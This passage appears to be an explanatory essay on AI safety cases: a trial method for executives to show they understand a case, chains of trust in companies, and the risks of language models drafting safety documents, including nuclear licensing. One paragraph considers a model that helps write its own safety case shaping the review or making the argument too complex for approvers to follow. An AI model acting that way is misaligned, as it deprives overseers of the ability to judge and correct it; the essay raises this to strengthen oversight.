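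The team hoped to build on Google DeepMind's published safety case for the same model, but that case assumed DeepMind's own internal oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. The reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm was also 100 times RobotCorp's $10 million limit on losses. The team narrowed the plan to product developers and added controls. Finally, it changed the chief executive's decision from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence.

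The team considered this its main finding, because trying to justify its understanding had led it to change the system and the decision. That is a real benefit, but ordinary hazard analysis might have produced some of the same changes, and no second team worked without the method for comparison. The safety case was also far from finished. It set a target of 1 in 10,000 without saying where the number came from, and because the company didn't exist, it had no real evidence that the new controls worked.

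The second subject was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The team only sketched how the method would apply, but could still identify which parts of the argument were less well justified. They had to rely more on theory and indirect evidence because nobody has a superhuman AI to test.

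The team devised tests covering all four objects and all five capabilities but did not try them on anyone, so there is no evidence yet that the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a safety case from one who has been well briefed. Encouragingly, when team members prepared the statements, they found gaps in their own understanding of a case they had spent weeks writing, and an executive who reads only a summary probably has more.

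Relying on others is harder to justify in a large company. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If each of the three has a 90% chance of being right to trust the next person down, all three are right only about 73% of the time. Barrett and colleagues leave open how a chief executive without the relevant expertise could show that such a chain deserves her trust. She could at least shorten it by talking to the safety engineers directly.

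The RobotCorp trial also suggests that the right authors may work for different companies, because DeepMind knows the model and RobotCorp knows the robots. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply a safety case for the model and state the conditions under which the case holds, as component suppliers already do under IEC 61508. The customer's engineers would then know which assumptions they had to check.

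Nobody could honestly claim to understand a frontier model's whole safety argument. An approver may still know enough to sign if she understands how the argument works and what it depends on, and has good reasons to trust the people responsible for the rest. In some cases she won't know enough, and the method allows for a verdict of "insufficient". A chief executive who reached that verdict would have a reason not to release the model. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it may also be useful to discover that nobody can understand a very advanced AI.

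### When AI drafts the safety case

Writing a safety case used to teach the author about the system. The engineer at the chemical plant had to look up the heat of vaporisation, and a more careful engineer would have asked what was really in the tanks. If a language model had filled in the number, the calculation might have looked just as good even though nobody had thought about the solvent. Bloomfield worries about such documents, which make a coherent safety case weaker evidence that anyone understood the system.

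*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes efforts already under way in the nuclear industry to speed up approval by drafting licensing documents with language models. Supporters say the engineers will get drafts "ready for review and refinement". A human would formally remain in charge, but would be reviewing a fluent draft instead of working out the argument, and a missing hazard is harder to notice than a wrong paragraph.

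AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the US government to ban generative AI from this work, mainly because language models make mistakes and even small errors can matter in a nuclear plant. Khlaaf was also alarmed by US Department of Energy slides, which she told 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* went as far as "the elimination of human intervention".

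The objection that models make mistakes gets weaker as models improve, and human authors make mistakes too. Bloomfield's objection would apply even to a flawless safety case drafted by a model, because the people running the plant might not know which assumptions it rested on, or notice when one of them stopped being true.

A complete ban would also rule out some good uses. Bloomfield and Rushby think language models could greatly help to put arguments into formal logic. A model could also compare a safety case with its hazard log. At the Nimrod handover, it might have found in seconds that hazard H73 was still open and unclassified. This kind of help gives the author more questions to answer, which a finished draft from a model may not do.

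AI developers face a further problem that nuclear plant operators don't, because the model that helps to write the safety case may be the one the case is about. Barrett and colleagues consider how such a model could interfere, for example by shaping the review or making the argument too complex for the approver to follow. Even a model with no hidden goals could damage the case through ordinary errors. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the safety case address how far readers can rely on documents the model helped to produce.

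A personal understanding statement is also a document, so an executive could have a model draft that too. In one test proposed by Barrett and colleagues, the approver has to defend the safety case without automated help, which would make a model's draft less useful. In another, she has to find the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI. Both tests would take time on launch day, and an executive could fail them in front of her staff, which may be why a company would prefer the written statement.
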